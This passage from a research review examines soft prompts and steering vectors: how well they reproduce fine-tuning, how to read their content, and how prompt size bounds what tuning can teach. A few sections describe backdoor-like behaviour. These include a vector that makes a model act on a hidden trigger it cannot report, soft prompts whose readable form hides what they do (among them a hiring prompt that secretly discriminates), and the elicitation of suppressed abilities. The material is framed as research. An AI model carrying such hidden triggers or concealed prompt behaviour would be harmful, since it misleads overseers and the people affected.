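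They then replaced the prompt with a written instruction to question and check each intermediate result. This closed only 2.1 percent of the gap, while a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1 percent. An instruction to check is therefore a poor substitute for the trained vectors, whereas adding "To" to the prompt reproduced most of the effect of Qwen's last-layer vector. However, the two tests used different measures. The experiment with instructions compared probabilities at every position instead of measuring accuracy, and adding "To" might also score low on that comparison.

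The prompt can affect an answer in two ways. Answer tokens can attend to it directly, or they can attend to question tokens that have attended to it. When only the answer tokens could attend to the prompt, 80 percent of the improvement remained, compared with 33 percent when only the question tokens could. These add up to more than 100 percent, so some of the improvement can come through either path.

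This prompt also does more than add a fixed vector. With only the direct path open, the researchers replaced what each answer token receives from the prompt at layer 5 with the average across answer tokens, and the share of the improvement that remained fell from 80 to 28 percent. The prefixes that Petrov and colleagues studied seemed to act much more like a fixed vector. But the GPT-OSS analysis covers only one prompt and gives no confidence intervals.

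Prompts can also show whether training in one subject changed something more general. Zhang and colleagues distilled one prompt from each of four teachers, in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, and placed the prompts one after another in a smaller Qwen model. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 6.5 points, so some of what the mathematics teacher learned is evidently useful outside mathematics.

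*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed vector at each layer to imitate teacher models. When the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, the vectors recovered over 85 percent of the gain from that training on most tasks. They did much worse with teachers trained by other methods, and sometimes failed completely. These failures make the success with reinforcement learning more informative, because they show that such vectors can't imitate every teacher. The vectors also did worse as the teacher's outputs moved further from the original model's, so this difference between teachers may come from the size of the change rather than the training method.

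### When fine-tuning itself adds a constant vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examined the fine-tuned model directly. It used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix. The vector LoRA adds to the activations can differ from token to token, so it need not act like a constant vector.

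The fine-tuned models had generalised in surprising ways. One model was trained to choose the risky option in a series of scenarios that never labelled the options as risky, and it afterwards described itself as a risk-taker. In another task, a model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the city.

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these additions lay along the same line. The average of the additions from the training example, used as a steering vector, also produced the generalisation, though less reliably than LoRA. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on these tasks.

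They propose that the model already represents a concept such as riskiness and uses it in many later computations, so moving the activations towards it changes many kinds of answer at once. In support, the tokens closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But the tokens closest to the vector for Tokyo made no sense, and training from different random starting points gave vectors with low similarity to one another, which fits less well with a single existing direction.

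A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. In one task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. A vector added at the last token made it do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably works by shifting the last position's query towards the trigger's key, so it has much less effect when the trigger is absent. When the researchers restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. Conditional behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore not good evidence that the training added a conditional rule. However, neither LoRA nor the vector generalised to making the model report that it had a trigger.

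### What else could explain the match

There are several alternatives to the conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills. The simplest is that the model learned the required answer format. In the 2025 experiments, a correct answer scored zero unless the model put it in a marked box, which may account for much of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.6 to 73.8 percent. Learning to use the box could also be called bringing out an existing ability, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. This objection applies less to the Instruct version of Llama, which started at 66 percent. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that an unsuitable prompt template probably made the model's starting accuracy look too low.

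The existing ability may also be partly memory. MATH-500 is one of the six tests in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with automatic checking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Rewarding Qwen's solutions at random raised its score on the test by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of the gain from rewarding correct answers must come from something already in the model. The review treats it as an open question whether that is a skill, remembered problems, or both.

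Memorized answers probably do not explain the whole match, because both methods also raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Full fine-tuning raised it from 2.2 to 13.3 percent, and vectors at every layer raised it to 17.8 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two methods is weak evidence that vectors work better.

Fine-tuning may also connect existing representations to new behaviour, which is different from amplifying them. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops and tries another approach. They had the base Llama 3.1 8B read solutions written by a version fine-tuned for reasoning, and computed a vector from the base model's activations shortly before each backtracking step. Adding this vector made the fine-tuned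 model backtrack more often but had no such effect on the base model. The representation evidently existed before fine-tuning, but its link to backtracking seems to have come from the training. However, this result comes from a single pair of models, and a trained vector might make the base model backtrack where the computed one failed.

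## Reading the content of tuned prompts and vectors

A tuned soft prompt might contain a question, a small sentiment dictionary, or something with no name in English. Accuracy scores and control experiments give only indirect evidence of this, so several groups have tried to describe the content of tuned prompts and vectors in words. One can test such a description by giving it to the frozen model as an ordinary prompt, without the trained numbers, and checking whether the behaviour returns. The word "To" did well in such a test for Qwen's last-layer vector, but a written instruction to check each result was a poor substitute for the GPT-OSS prompt.

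### Looking up the nearest words

The simplest method compares each trained vector $p$ with the embeddings $e_w$ of all the words in the vocabulary, and picks the word with the highest dot product:

$$w(p) = \arg\max_w \; e_w \cdot p.$$

This makes sense at the last layer, because the model scores tokens by taking their dot products with the final hidden state. But a soft prompt enters at the input, and many layers still have to process it.

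*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Four vectors trained to make its answers concise had "London" among their nearest words, along with the Bengali for "of individuals" and the Korean for "became". All the similarities were around 0.09. Gemma has about 262,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,560 numbers. If those embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the best match for a random vector would also score about 0.09.

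A tuned vector's nearest token can be uninformative even when the match is close. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained four prompts of ten vectors each, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a similarity of about 0.8. Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may mislead.

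Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the comparison can be. They trained soft prompts to do one task while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. If the text has $m$ words with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_m$, and the prompt has vectors $p_1,\dots,p_m$, they minimised

$$L_{\text{task}}(p_1,\dots,p_m) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert p_i - e_i\rVert^2.$$

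The second term keeps each vector close to its assigned word, and $\gamma = 0.01$ sets the term's strength. The experiments used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and 62 assigned texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table compares these prompts with prompts of the same length trained only on the task. The last column shows how well the nearest words match the assigned text. All figures are percentages.

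| Task | Accuracy, task only | Accuracy, tied to an unrelated text | Match with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| Topic of a news article | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt for grading film reviews read, word for word, as computer code that limits a number to a given range. Its accuracy was 50.5 percent, as good as an unrestricted prompt's. Khashabi and colleagues also constrained prompts to read as correct descriptions of their own tasks. These prompts lost about 1.5 percent of their accuracy on average, at least as much as prompts constrained to read as irrelevant texts.

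The explanation is partly geometric, since many different vectors have the same nearest word. With the dot product, for instance, doubling a vector never changes its nearest word, and a small move in any direction usually doesn't either. A prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 numbers, so it can vary in many ways without changing its nearest words. The layers that follow can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output. In line with this, the restriction reduced the smallest GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews by 1.2 percent and GPT-2-XL's by only 0.2 percent. Very short prompts had less room to vary, and with four vectors the match with the assigned text stayed below 60 percent.

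Khashabi and colleagues started each prompt at the embeddings of its assigned text and kept it there, so they proved only that misleading prompts exist. The words nearest to an ordinary tuned prompt could still carry some information. One way to test this is to replace every trained vector with its nearest word and run the model again. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* did this for a Qwen model that locates objects in images, using prompts of one to three vectors. Across nine image datasets, the trained vectors raised the average score from 8.9 to 13.1, while their nearest words raised it to 9.9, about a quarter of the gain. The main text claims that the words retain most of the adaptation, but the appendix reports only a third, and only for the six datasets on which the words helped at all.

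Misleading prompts are also a security risk. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt's vectors describe a fair procedure, but the prompt makes the model discriminate against a minority.

One remedy for unreadable prompts is to train them for readability as well as accuracy. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the two goals conflict. The experiments on GPT-2 also suggest that training could meet both goals with fluent text unrelated to the task.

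### Letting the model describe its own prompt

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, let the model's own layers process the prompt before trying to read it. Their method, InSPEcT, moves activations from one run to another, as Future Lens does:

1. Run the frozen model on the soft prompt and copy the activations at all its positions after a chosen layer.
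2. Run the model on a text that lists other tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends in a row of placeholder letters.
3. At a chosen layer, replace the activations of the placeholders with the copied ones, and let the model continue the text.

If the model processes the soft prompt as a task description, it should write a description in the same format. For a prompt trained to judge film reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally improved as the prompts got better at their tasks, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than shorter ones.

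Ramati and colleagues scored each description by its word overlap with correct descriptions and by the share of the task's labels it mentioned. Mentioning the labels is weak evidence that the model is describing the task, because training makes a soft prompt raise the probability of those words as answers, and its activations may still do so in another text. When the researchers left out the list of other tasks, a prompt for sorting news made the model write "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and continue with politics, health and fashion. The labels therefore did not come from the examples in the list, but this output looks more like a string of answers than a description.

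Three of the descriptions also did much worse than the soft prompts when Ramati and colleagues used them as ordinary prompts. Accuracy fell from 90 to 75 percent on film reviews and from 96 to 62 percent on telling subjective from objective sentences, where guessing gives about 50. On news topics it fell from 95 to 8.4 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, although the description named all four topics. The description was a bare list with no instruction to answer with one of the topics, so its format may explain much of this failure. The researchers point out that they did not design the method to produce replacement prompts.

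They had a more convincing result on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data for this task, certain words are known to occur more often with one label than with the others, so training can produce a prompt that relies on them. The researchers copied the activations of ten soft prompts, at several stages of training, into a question about which features distinguish the labels, and checked whether these words appeared in the answers. When a word did appear, the model tended to predict the associated label too often for sentences containing that word. If the label was correct for 65 percent of such sentences, the model might assign it to 70 percent. When the word didn't appear, this bias averaged about zero.

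Here the description predicted errors that the researchers could measure separately, and the prediction could have failed. But the evidence is only a correlation. The problem words and the bias may both simply increase as training goes on, and the statistical test pools many measurements from the same ten prompts.

Omissions from a description are harder to interpret. For film reviews graded on a five-point scale, many descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With the prompts described this way, the model still answered "terrible" for 43.1 percent of the reviews for which that was the correct grade.

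InSPEcT also depends heavily on the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most pairs of layers produce nonsense, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 pairs. When they chose the best pair on one set of classification tasks and used it on others, the descriptions contained no correct labels. Someone who already knows what a prompt does can look for the pair that gives the right description, but this isn't possible for an unknown prompt.

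### New words that the model can define

A trained vector is easier to ask about if it has a name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding a new word to a model's vocabulary, using it in otherwise ordinary sentences, and training only its embedding. The loss is lower when the model prefers responses with the desired property. Since nothing else is trained, the model's output doesn't change unless the word appears. The new word is in effect a one-vector soft prompt inside a sentence.

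Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for concepts such as flattery, text length and incorrect answers, then asked the model what the words meant. The model defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such definitions, the researchers inserted them into the model's context and measured whether they controlled the same concepts as the words. They call this plug-in evaluation, and it is the simplest form of the ordinary-prompt test.

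The test showed that some definitions contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that human readers see as unrelated but that affect the model in a similar way. A description can therefore work as a prompt without helping a person understand the concept.

In a more extreme example, Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, computed steering vectors that make a model answer in German. Akar then searched for short texts that, when placed after each question, gave the model nearly the same activations just before its answer as the vectors did. With these texts, the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 answered 86.7 percent of 30 English questions in German, compared with 90 percent when the vectors were added. A small Qwen model reached 96.7 percent with its texts. Each question had its own text in these tests, but a single text trained on 20 questions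 still made Gemma answer 73.3 percent of 30 new ones in German. Ordinary tokens can therefore reproduce most of the vectors' effect. But the texts were mostly unreadable, so reading them may not reveal what the vectors do. Akar also trained soft prompts for the same purpose, but replacing their vectors with the nearest words produced no German answers.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into English. To get soft prompts with known meanings, they took language tasks with written instructions and trained a prompt of 20 vectors for each. The translator learned to write each task's instructions from its vectors. They used 539 tasks for training, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and kept 96 for testing.

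For each test task, they generated ten descriptions, kept the one that worked best as a prompt on the task's training examples, and tested it on new examples. They scored the model's answers by their overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the descriptions averaged 0.22, which the paper reports as 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent.

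The 32 percent compares raw scores, without subtracting what the model scores with a prompt that says nothing about the task, so it isn't a share of the improvement. It also doesn't mean that the translator lost two thirds of the content. The original written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, and a quarter of the translator's descriptions matched or beat them on the test tasks. Much of a soft prompt's advantage must therefore come from things that a correct instruction doesn't supply, such as the exact form of the answers or regularities in the training examples.

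This translator cannot describe those extra things, which someone studying a prompt would most like to know. It learned to describe the task, because the instructions contained nothing about how the soft prompt solves it. A prompt that relied on the length of reviews would probably get the same description as one that relied on their meaning. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training on tasks built from known smaller steps.

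The descriptions carry information from the vectors. About 84 percent of them did at least as well as a generic prompt that asked the model to predict the output. They also worked on GPT-4o mini, another company's model, with no drop in performance, so they do not depend on synonyms that only Llama recognizes. The translator named at least some of the right labels for six of seven outside datasets.

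However, its wrong descriptions are as fluent as its correct ones. It described the prompt for grading film reviews from terrible to great as a way to sort sentences into invitations, calls to share a tweet and other information. It recognised that another prompt separated subjective from objective text, but added that the texts were reviews of food products on Amazon, when they were about films. A reader who didn't know the tasks could not tell which details were right, whereas InSPEcT's failures tend to be easy to recognise.

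Researchers have extended the idea to activations in general. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations from another run as input and answer questions about them in plain language. One could give it a steering vector and ask what the vector does. As with the translator, the danger is that the oracle may answer fluently even when a tuned vector is unlike anything in its training, so its answers also need testing against the model's behaviour.

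### Training the prompt inside a phrase

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* trains the prompt so that the model itself can describe it. It puts the four trained vectors in the gap of a phrase such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." or "You should ___.", instead of in front of the user's message, and varies the phrase during training. The vectors then have to function as a word or short expression.

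The first experiments trained vectors to make Gemma 3 4B behave as it does with a written instruction, so the right description was known in advance. For "Be concise.", vectors in front of the message closed 97 percent of the gap between the model's probabilities with and without the instruction, and vectors inside a phrase closed 99 percent. When asked what the instruction meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." for the vectors in front of the message, and "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." for those inside a phrase.

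When the vectors tuned for an instruction to answer in Spanish were placed in front of the message, the model wrote its descriptions in Spanish. The behaviour appeared in the description itself, as the news topics may have done with InSPEcT. When the vectors were placed inside a phrase, the model wrote "Please respond in Spanish."

To see what had changed inside the model, the study used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. In its basic form it computes

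$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ resemble $x$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so one might get the label "brevity" and another "questions in Spanish". Because the autoencoder learns from ordinary text, a large reconstruction error suggests that an activation is unlike those that text produces.

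At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the reconstruction error for the "concise" vectors was about 50 times the error for random words when the vectors were in front of the message. When they were inside a phrase, the error fell to nearly that of random words. The study also counted how many of the features active for the original instruction were also active for the trained vectors. The last row of the table is for a different kind of target, a steering vector that turns the model from a helpful assistant into a dramatic literary narrator.

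| Target behaviour | Features active for the original | Shared, vectors in front | Shared, vectors in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answers in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary narrator | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

A phrase recovers only a small share of the original instruction's features, so the study's conclusion that it recovers them is too strong. The shared features include relevant ones, such as those for brevity and for Spanish, but they make up only 7 percent of the features active for "Be concise." and 13 percent for Spanish. For the literary narrator, they make up 2 percent and include none of the steering vector's strongest features, which concern tone. In that case, the vectors in front of the message activated only 21 features, all of them shared, while those inside a phrase activated 92, of which 73 were shared. Some of the increase in overlap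 therefore comes from activating more features.

The literary narrator is the harder test of description because it has no underlying written instruction. Readability and performance again conflicted. The vectors closed 76 percent of the gap when placed in front of the message but only 66 percent when placed inside a phrase. The model's descriptions of the vectors inside a phrase included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator." Others referred to things that apparently do not exist, such as "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos" and a "Bijagalese windjammer". *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account by the same author, adds the novelist William S. Burroughs and argues that the descriptions complement one another by capturing different sides of the behaviour.

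On that reading, it is hard to see what description would count as wrong. A simpler possible explanation for the invented names is that the vectors make the model write extravagant literary prose, even when it is describing the vectors. This would be a subtler form of the Spanish problem. The ordinary-prompt test would help, but neither account reports one. One could instruct Gemma to emulate Ballard, without any vectors, and measure how much of the gap to the steered model the instruction closes. If the invented names closed as much of the gap as the real ones, they would be machine-only synonyms.

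The method may also explain why models can define the new words that Hewitt and colleagues introduced, since those words appear in sentences during training. Nobody seems to have tested this by training such a word with and without a surrounding sentence.

### When the description owes little to the prompt

A description that works well as a prompt may contain almost no information from the trained vectors. The object-detection study tested for this by having the frozen Qwen model describe the objects in each training image with the trained vectors in place. The model then condensed these descriptions into one written instruction, which the researchers gave to the frozen model without the vectors.

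The written instructions averaged 12.5 points across 20 image collections, compared with 10.8 when the model received only the object names. They matched the best automatic method in the comparison for finding word prompts. Taken alone, these results suggest that the researchers had translated the soft prompts into English.

But they also ran the procedure without the trained vectors, and the resulting instructions scored 12.2. Nearly all the benefit came from having the model describe the images and summarise its descriptions. The soft prompt added 0.3 points on average, helping on ten collections and hurting on the other ten. Each result came from a single training run. When they repeated the training from other random starting points on a subset of the collections, the scores changed by 28 percent on average, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be noise.

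Kongsomjit and colleagues have no equally strict control. Their generic prompt shows what the model does without a task description, but they chose the best of the translator's ten descriptions and did not choose the generic prompt the same way. A fairer comparison would give the translator the soft prompt for another task, again choose the best of its ten descriptions, and measure how much of the 0.22 remains.

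The arithmetic experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives better evidence that a model can describe a prompt. When asked about the ten trained vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When two numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the right operation, as in "Multiply 53 by 93." Both operations took the same kind of numbers, so the difference in the model's answers must have come from the vectors. The model's accuracy in describing a prompt did not depend on how well the prompt worked. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the right answer 96 percent of the time, yet the model misdescribed it more often than any other, usually as an exercise in continuing a sequence.

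## Telling an existing ability from one taught by the tuning

Researchers often argue that a tuned probe of a few thousand numbers cannot hold a complex skill, so if training the probe produces the skill, the frozen model must already have had it. This argument is most convincing for very small tunings. For example, Morris and colleagues trained a Qwen model to solve school-level word problems by tuning only 26 bytes.

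One can restate the argument in bits. Let $K(\text{skill})$ be the length of the shortest complete description of a skill, and $K(\text{skill} \mid \theta)$ the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the frozen model. If a tuning with $B$ bits of trained numbers produces the skill, then roughly

$$K(\text{skill} \mid \theta) \le B,$$

and the frozen model must supply at least $K(\text{skill}) - B$ bits. A method for solving word problems surely takes far more than 26 bytes to describe, so nearly all of it must come from the Qwen model. But a soft prompt of 20 vectors for the small GPT-2 takes up about 30 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. If a crude method for sorting film reviews fits into that, the inequality doesn't tell us where the skill came from.

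Even when most of the information must have come from the model, the model may have supplied only the component abilities, which the tuning then combined. For example, Petrov and colleagues' prefix combined sorting with addition.

### Prompt length as a measure of distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns the argument into a measurement. If one trained vector is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is close to what the model does anyway, and if it takes hundreds, the behaviour is distant. Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on data $D$ with a soft prompt of $n$ vectors. The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold $T$:

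$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}.$$

Most tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby mainly looks for the point of saturation, where one more vector lowers the loss by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$S(M,D) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) - L(M,D,n+1) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

Activation and prompt tuning are meant to help developers find behaviours that some input could bring out, including those that fine-tuning has suppressed. A handwritten prompt may fail because nobody thought of the right wording, but gradient descent can use the model's weights to find a better prompt.

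Nordby tested Pythia, a family of small open models, in versions with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The table gives the loss for different numbers of trained vectors.

| Task | Model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token | 410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a string of nine tokens | 410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predicting ordinary text | 410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
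| Skipping ahead eight tokens | 410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path through a grid | 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves | 160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

The two extremes gave the expected results. A single vector was almost enough to make the models repeat one token, and no prompt improved their prediction of ordinary text, which their original training had already optimised.

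The intermediate distances are harder to interpret. The nine-token string was always "the great and terrible meowster jones", so the prompt had to store it. The prompt's greater distance therefore partly reflects the length of the string rather than the difficulty of repeating it. Nordby suspects that the prompts in the skipping task may only push the model towards common tokens.

For pathfinding, the model received an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and had to write the moves from one point to another. In one sample its answer was perfect, and in another it called a solvable grid unsolvable. Nordby gives no overall success rate. Much of the early improvement was probably in format, since with one vector the smallest model wrote well-formed moves that had little to do with the grid. The 64-vector prompt did worse than the 16-vector one, possibly because Nordby had to stop training early.

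In chess, the loss kept falling as the prompt grew well beyond 64 vectors, reaching 0.92 with 512 vectors and 0.91 with 1,024. Yet even the best prompt seldom produced legal moves. Nordby concludes that these models may have no significant chess ability, and that the prompts use many small mechanisms to improve surface features such as notation.

The chess prompts may also have stored facts about chess. Nordby generated each vector from the two players' ratings with its own small neural network. For 1,024 vectors in the 160-million-weight model, these networks have about 100 million trained numbers in total. Even the prompt for a single pair of ratings has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers, so the premise that a few numbers cannot hold a skill doesn't apply. Nordby also didn't run the same tuning on a model with random weights, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on Pythia's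 training.

### How much one vector can store

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a one-vector soft prompt can hold. They trained a separate vector for each passage. Given that vector and the preceding tokens, the frozen Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit was the same for old books and for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model cannot simply have remembered the passages. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

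To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, they compared how many bits the model needs to encode a passage with and without the vector:

$$\text{information gain} = H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{model + vector}}.$$

The average gain was 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 bits for random words, so the vector supplied about the same amount of information in both cases. The limit is longer for books because the model can predict English.

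A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can nominally hold 65,536 bits, so the training used only about 7 percent of its capacity. A lower practical capacity strengthens the argument from size, because more of the skill must then come from the model. However, this figure reflects the training method Kuratov and colleagues used, and another method might store more.

They also tested Pythia-160M, the model for which Nordby trained the longest chess prompts. One vector stored about 400 to 500 bits (50 to 60 bytes), and capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, up to the 32 they tried. If that continued, a prompt of 1,024 vectors could hold between 50 and 65 kilobytes, enough for a large table of common openings. Because a single vector holds so little, Nordby's shortest distances are decent evidence of an existing ability, but a gain that takes hundreds of vectors could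 come largely from information stored in the prompt.

### Teaching a model a random function

*Beyond Owls* describes a vector that makes a version of Qwen3.6 imitate a random neural network. This requires producing correct answers to new inputs, which is harder than storing one passage. The network has 420 weights and turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. Written prompts did not get the model to imitate it. Even with 128 solved examples in the prompt, the model's answers were slightly worse than always giving the average output.

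The researchers scored the vector's answers with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. If $t_i$ are the correct values, $p_i$ the predictions and $\bar t$ the average correct value, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - p_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

Suppose the correct values are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the predictions are off by 1, 1, 1 and 3, the squared errors add up to 12, and $R^2$ is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

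The table compares the vector with three alternatives. The linear fit computes each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs, without a language model. The fine-tuned model is Qwen with its weights trained on 50,000 examples of the task. The student is another copy of Qwen, trained only to imitate the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text.

| Inputs | Linear fit | Tuned vector | Student | Fine-tuned model |
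|---|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| The same numbers in English words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector beat the linear fit on new whole numbers, so it had captured some of the function's curvature. The frozen model did not have this ability before, and the training examples were the only source of information about the function. This refutes the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features.

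This result doesn't refute the argument from size, because the vector has 2,048 numbers, almost five times as many as the random network has weights. At 16 bits each, the network's 420 weights take up 6,720 bits. In the one-billion-weight Llama that Kuratov and colleagues tested, vectors of 2,048 numbers stored about 2,200 bits. If the same holds for Qwen, the vector could store a rough copy of the function but perhaps not a precise one, and an $R^2$ of 0.39 is consistent with that. A real test of the argument would need a target network with many more weights than the vector has numbers.

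The evidence is also narrow. The researchers trained a vector for only one of the three random networks, the one on which the student had done best.

Adding 0.5 to the inputs barely changes the correct outputs, because the random network first divides its inputs by 50. Nearly all the new inputs also lie between numbers that occurred in training. A model that had learned the function in a general form should therefore have done almost as well as before. The drop in $R^2$ to 0.11 suggests that the vector's solution depends on how the numbers are written. The vector's average error was still about the same as the linear fit's (4.45 against 4.48), so the low $R^2$ must come from some unusually large errors.

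The second task was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, which the model could already do some of the time. A tuned vector raised accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 percent, while the best written instruction reached only 29.8. The 48.8 figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the vector's training settings on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. All the correct answers in training were between 0 and 10. On 1,500 lists where the correct answer was between 11 and 15, the model with the vector got none right.

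This failure does not show that the vector taught the model to count, because the original model got only 0.1 percent of the higher counts right and so had hardly any ability there to bring out. The vector may have improved a weak counting ability, or it may have taught the model something simpler, such as which answers are common or that it should add a little to estimates that tend to be too low. Comparing the errors before and after tuning would help distinguish these explanations. A student trained on unrelated text from a letter-counting model got 11.1 percent of the higher counts right, so what a model learns from smaller counts can partly carry over to higher ones.

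### Abilities in untrained networks

An ability can also be present in a network that has learned nothing. Genewein and colleagues took a transformer with one attention layer and random weights, and trained six soft-prompt vectors, or 768 numbers, to make it predict flips of a coin with an unknown bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best possible prediction for the next flip is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

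so the network has to keep track of the share of heads. With the tuned prompt, it came close to this ideal.

This is probably because attention averages over earlier positions even when its weights are random. The share of heads is then available in the layer's output, and the prompt only has to make the network use it. In a sense the ability already existed, but it came from the network's design rather than from training. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older design without attention. A random-model control can reveal this kind of ability when the task is simple enough. On a random BERT, OptiPrompt could do little more than repeat common answers.

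The untrained transformer's predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length of the sequences used for tuning. When Genewein and colleagues tuned a prompt for a pretrained transformer, its predictions stayed good up to 200 flips. The pretrained transformer had the easier task of predicting a single known coin, so the comparison is only suggestive.

They also found a case where tuning fails although the model has the components it needs. The pretrained transformer had learned to predict coins of every bias. They tried to adapt it to sequences that each came from one of two coins, one landing heads 20 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. No prompt of six vectors made its predictions optimal. Using 25 vectors did not help, but training the weights did. A failed tuning is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) adds that people have sometimes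 brought out hidden abilities in real models long after their release.

### Tests that can separate the two

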